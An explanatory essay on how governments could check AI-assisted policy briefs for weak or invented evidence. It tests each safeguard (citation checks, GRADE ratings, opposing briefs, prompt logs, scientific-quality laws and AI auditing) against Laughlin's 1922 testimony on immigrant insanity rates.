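A correction that comes after a law has passed may change nothing for decades, so the most useful safeguards work before officials act on a brief. One claim can be used to test them all. In November 1922, Harry Laughlin told the House immigration committee that hospitals for the insane held 157.53% of the number of Italian-born patients he expected. An AI adviser, had one existed, might have summarized his testimony for a congressman as "Italian immigrants are 58% more prone to insanity than the average American because of their heredity."

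The sentence omits serious weaknesses in Laughlin's survey. He did not allow for age, and he counted inmates rather than everyone who was ill. His survey also did not show that the patients had inherited their illness.

### Checking references and tracing sources

A program can look up each reference in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and compare the author, title and year with those in the brief. Journal publishers already do this routinely. A language model can then compare the cited passage with the sentence that cites it. The Crossref check would probably have kept the invented studies out of the MAHA report and the South African draft policy.

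Registries are less useful for the consultants' reports, old books and local surveys that government briefs often cite. Suppose a document has 500 references, ten of them invented. A program that flags 95% of the invented references and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag about 34, of which only nine or ten are invented. An official who checks the first few and finds nothing wrong may ignore the rest.

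The 1922 sentence would pass both checks. Laughlin's testimony exists and contains the figure, and he did blame the inborn qualities of recent immigrants.

Tracing the claim to its origin would reveal a little more. Cochrane's reviewers group all the reports of one study and count the study once. An adviser that did the same could print "one survey" beside the claim, however many congressmen and newspapers had repeated it. This would be a useful warning, though a single survey can still be right.

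Software is also more likely to make a mistake when tracing a longer citation trail. If it identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, it will get a whole chain of five links right only 77% of the time. A background paper for an IPCC workshop (2026), which the Panel has not endorsed, warns that such errors compound when AI agents do multi-step research.

### GRADE and the IPCC's uncertainty language

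GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) is a method that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Under the usual rules, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems in any of five areas, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

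| Area | What reviewers ask | Laughlin's figure for Italians |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the method favour one answer? | Yes, it compared a mostly adult group with a population that included many children |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree? | There was only one survey |
| Indirectness | Did the researchers measure what the claim is about? | No, they counted inmates, but the claim is about inherited illness |
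| Imprecision | Could chance explain the result? | Probably not, since chance would move the ratio by only about seven percentage points |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable studies missing? | One survey cannot show this |

Laughlin's survey was observational, so under GRADE its evidence would start at low certainty, and either the bias or the indirectness would be enough to reduce it to very low. A brief that followed GRADE might say, "One survey found more Italian-born patients in hospitals than expected, but it did not allow for age and is very weak evidence about heredity."

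This works only if the person or model doing the rating reads the method. Policy Atlas uses only titles and abstracts, and an abstract of Laughlin's survey would probably not have mentioned the missing age adjustment. Policy Atlas chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate at classifying 90 documents that people had labelled. With a sample that small, a model that got 81 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 82% to 95%. The test also measured whether models could recognise a type of study, which is easier than noticing a missing age adjustment.

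The IPCC uses a different scale. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into one of five levels of confidence. When it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Agreement is informative when experts have examined the evidence separately. In 1922, however, a rating for agreement could have made Laughlin's claim look stronger, because few biologists had objected in public and a reader could easily have mistaken the silence of the rest for agreement.

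Readers also misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in 24 countries tended to read them as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

AI advisers can leave out these ratings. Soares-Weiser reports that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many never open the original. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) warn that chatbots could dilute the IPCC's carefully chosen wording. They suggest that the IPCC could prepare a dataset of its main statements, with their confidence levels, for developers to train on. A government department could also require each rating to stay in the same sentence as its claim, which a simple program can check.

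### Required dissent and opposing briefs

A department could require every brief to give the strongest objection to its main claim and the reason for that objection, not just note that experts disagree.

The wording of the rule would have mattered in 1922. A search for published criticism of Laughlin's report that November would have found none, because the report was new. Herbert Jennings published his criticism in December 1923, about four months before the House voted. A rule that required the best objection anyone could construct would have worked sooner, because federal statisticians had already compared native and foreign-born patients of the same age. A drafter who knew their work could have spotted the problem immediately.

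A drafter who rejects an objection may present it badly. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologists Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people had more original ideas when a member of their group really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An AI-written objection may also prompt fewer original ideas than real disagreement, though the study did not test AI.

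Under a stronger version of the rule, separate teams or systems write opposing briefs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. However, each question had one correct answer and the models could quote the story as evidence, whereas there may be no passage that settles a dispute about phone bans.

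Emanuel Celler's attack on Laughlin's method suggests that an opposing team would probably have caught the fault in the 1922 claim. But two teams using the same model could miss the same fault, and even a good opposing brief is useless if the minister doesn't read it.

Buck and colleagues describe how this could work for a climate assessment. Each team of IPCC authors could produce an official AI version of its chapter and explain where its own judgement differed. This might show what the experts add, but Buck and colleagues expect the experts to find it demanding and demoralising. Campaign groups could also use AI to produce rival "shadow" reports from the same literature, and readers could choose the version they liked best. A government that wants opposing briefs therefore has to decide in advance who writes them and make sure the same person reads both.

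### Prompts, logs and a named official

A log of an official's prompts would show whether the official asked a question once or kept asking until the adviser gave the desired answer. Most current rules require only that people disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result.

In evidence synthesis, the main guidance is Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), which James Thomas and colleagues published in 2025. It gives separate recommendations to reviewers, developers, publishers, funders and others. Under RAISE, reviewers should be able to justify their use of AI, report it when it makes or suggests a judgement, and remain responsible for the whole review. Cochrane and three similar organisations supported RAISE in a joint statement in November 2025, but RAISE does not bind governments. Rigorous evaluations of AI tools are lacking, according to the IPCC background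 paper, so reviewers may struggle to justify using them.

Two UN bodies have stricter rules. The UN Environment Programme required experts to write all the text of its latest global environmental assessment themselves, get approval before using generative AI and disclose any use publicly. The leaders of the IPCC's special report on cities have told its authors not to use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions or produce summaries or figures. Authors may use it for tasks such as searching and translation if they document and check the results. A seven-page table marks each use as permitted, prohibited or requiring caution. Every chapter team must declare its AI use, and support staff check all the text for AI use and plagiarism.

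These declarations rely heavily on honesty, since software often can't tell whether AI wrote a passage. A complete log is better evidence, but it can't show why a model treated one paper as relevant and another not. The background paper also raises the problem of reproducing a 2026 finding in 2029 if the company has changed or withdrawn the model. Setting a model to give the same answer every time would not solve the problem because, as Buck and colleagues point out, the model would repeat any misreading.

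The UK has a public register of algorithms under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Departments must describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no department had added a record since the requirement began, and the government published 14 the following month. The register describes tools rather than individual uses, so it would not contain the prompts behind a particular brief. A general assistant that an official uses for background research may not need an entry.

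The UK's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. The simplest way to do this is to name a responsible official, and experiments by Skitka and colleagues suggest that people check more carefully when they must answer for accuracy. But the official also needs time to check. The IPCC paper warns that authors may accept AI output by default because there is so much of it. It also asks how to prevent decisions from passing to those most comfortable with the tools instead of those who know the subject.

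The 1922 claim would have met all of these rules on openness and responsibility. The printed hearings recorded who had asked for the study and how Laughlin did it. Laughlin put his name to the figures, and Albert Johnson, the committee's chairman, vouched for them publicly. Johnson had to answer to the House and his voters, but most of the House agreed with him.

### American rules on scientific quality

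The US Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as part of a spending bill, required the White House budget office to write guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that federal agencies publish. Agencies must let affected people ask for corrections. If scientific information is likely to have a large effect on policy, agencies must normally disclose enough about the data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results.

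Critics of a laundered claim could use the Act to demand an answer from the agency that published it, but the Act is hard to enforce. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by the Salt Institute, an industry group that disputed official advice on salt and blood pressure. The court held that the Act gave nobody a legal right to accurate information. The Act would not have helped Jennings either, because it covers agencies, not evidence given to Congress.

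Companies can also use such a law against sound evidence. In 2002 an industry-backed group and corn growers petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over research linking the weedkiller atrazine to hormone disruption in frogs. They argued that the agency should not rely on such effects until it had validated tests for them. The following year the EPA said it could not yet regulate atrazine on the basis of hormone disruption because it lacked those tests. Demanding validated tests is reasonable, but the delay also favours companies that want to avoid regulation.

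President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, raises a similar problem. It sets nine requirements for the science that agencies do or use, including that it be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, sceptical of its own assumptions, and free of conflicts of interest. The White House science office issued guidance that June. Each agency must have a process for investigating violations, and a senior political appointee is responsible for it. Under this process, the agency can correct scientific information and discipline staff.

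Supporters of the order can point to real failures to reproduce published research and to officials who present worst-case assumptions as likely. A brief that faithfully followed the order's nine requirements would launder very little contested science. But many scientists object that an appointee can find some fault in almost any study and use it to dismiss evidence the government dislikes. For example, researchers can't repeat an oil spill to reproduce a study of it, and those who follow people's health for decades often can't publish the medical records. The White House had published the MAHA assessment, which cited nonexistent studies, the day before Trump signed the order.

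In 1922, an appointee could have used the order either to reject Laughlin's report or to defend it. One who opposed immigration restriction could have rejected the report for failing to question its assumptions. One who favoured restriction could have said that Laughlin's arithmetic was easy to reproduce, and dismissed Jennings because he had no better count of mentally ill Italians.

Rudner's argument implies that a demand for more proof is never neutral. An agency could limit abuse of such demands by publishing its standard of proof before it sees the studies and applying that standard to evidence on both sides.

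### Why the IPCC struggles to agree on AI rules

The IPCC has 195 member countries, and Buck and colleagues explain that any comprehensive AI policy would need their consensus. Consensus is difficult to reach even when nobody opposes having rules. At a session in Bangkok in March 2026, AI was one of 12 topics proposed for a review of the IPCC's procedures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil asked for guidelines on AI. Russia said that authors should not treat AI as an authoritative source, and Iraq stressed how much time AI could save.

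A country could accept all of these positions at once. The IPCC's legal officer also advised that the panel could deal with AI by changing its practice or guidance, without amending its formal rules. But countries disagreed about how to run the review. Many wanted a small group to start work between sessions, while India and Saudi Arabia objected to setting one up at that stage and wanted the secretariat to compile every member's proposals first. At the end of the session, the panel decided to consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate".

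Other disputes have taken up much of the Panel's attention. In October 2026 countries failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some want all three main reports ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028, and others want more time. The chair suspended the talks without a budget for the rest of the cycle. Countries met again online and agreed the 2027 budget in early December, but postponed the timeline talks once more (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

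The leaders of the cities report wrote their own guidance because authors can't wait for a formal policy. The IPCC (2026) also held a workshop on assessment methods in February to advise its leaders and authors. Such guidance is quicker to write and change than a policy that needs every government's consent. However, author teams may follow different rules, and critics could use the differences to attack the reports.

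Avoiding AI also has drawbacks. Roughly as many climate studies now come out each year as the first four IPCC assessments covered in total, so assessment authors can't read everything. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers who were non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper in English. A ban on AI translation would mainly burden these researchers.

The slow process is also a safeguard. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, with scientists present. If a similar body had reviewed the 1922 sentence, Italy's delegates would surely have refused to approve it, but they might also have refused a well-supported claim that embarrassed Italy. Buck and colleagues argue that governments rarely reopen the IPCC's findings in climate negotiations because they have already agreed to them. An AI summary, however accurate, would not have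 that prior agreement.

### The case for AI as an auditor

The best argument for using AI against laundering is that careful checking takes much less work with it. Programs far simpler than a language model have already found many errors. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used software to recalculate published significance tests. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistent result, and in about one in eight an error may have changed whether a finding counted as significant. The software took seconds per paper, but it could only check results written in a standard format.

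Language models can check both ordinary text and formatted results. In Pradhan and Goley's tests, the models recognised fabricated statistics when they examined them in isolation.

If an audit cost $3 per study, auditing all 40 studies in the brief on phone bans would cost $120. At that price the department could check every brief instead of a sample, and audit each study's method as well as its references. The IPCC background paper says AI cannot independently assess a study's rigour and that small improvements will not change this. Even if that is right, an AI auditor could be useful, because it only has to point out a possible fault for a person to confirm.

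An AI audit of the full hearing would probably have caught the 1922 claim. A human audit could have caught it too, but Jennings needed time and a class of students to carry out his.

Faults of judgement are harder to find than wrong sums. Laughlin's division was almost correct, and his serious fault was the comparison he chose. Epoch AI's tests found that models also remain weaker at open-ended research. The models that recognised fabricated statistics in isolation still gave them full weight when combining several sources, so an adviser should audit each study separately before it writes a summary.

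A department can measure how well its AI auditor works by planting errors in old briefs. If it plants 50 and the auditor finds 40, the auditor misses about one in five errors of that kind. The department should also count false alarms, and plant errors of judgement, such as a missing age adjustment, as well as wrong sums.

### Who has to answer the audit

An audit helps only if someone independent commissions it and the people in charge have to respond to it. Jennings's audit of Laughlin was independent and largely right, but Johnson ignored it, and he could have ignored a cheap AI audit just as easily.

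The history of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows that a scientific review can have more effect when people have a duty to respond to it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how a congressional research office reported in 1983 that there was "limited scientific evidence" for polygraph tests. At the time, American employers outside the federal government were using more than a million tests a year in hiring. A second review, by the National Academies in 2003, helped keep the tests out of courtrooms. Judges had a reason to read such reviews because they had to decide whether to admit the evidence. Employers had no such duty, and most private employers did not have to stop using the tests until Congress passed a law in 1988.

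A parliament's research service or a national audit office could commission the checks on AI advice, so that the department that wrote the brief would not choose the auditor or the prompt. The department could then be required to publish the audit with the brief and reply to each serious fault before a vote. The department could reject the criticism in its reply, but the people voting would see the disagreement.

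Making objections easier to produce would also help people who only want delay. If opponents of a policy used AI to generate 1,000 objections and each took half an hour to answer, one official would need about three months to reply. The duty to reply should therefore cover only faults that could change the conclusion. Someone has to decide which faults those are, and Johnson would have been the wrong person to decide whether age mattered.
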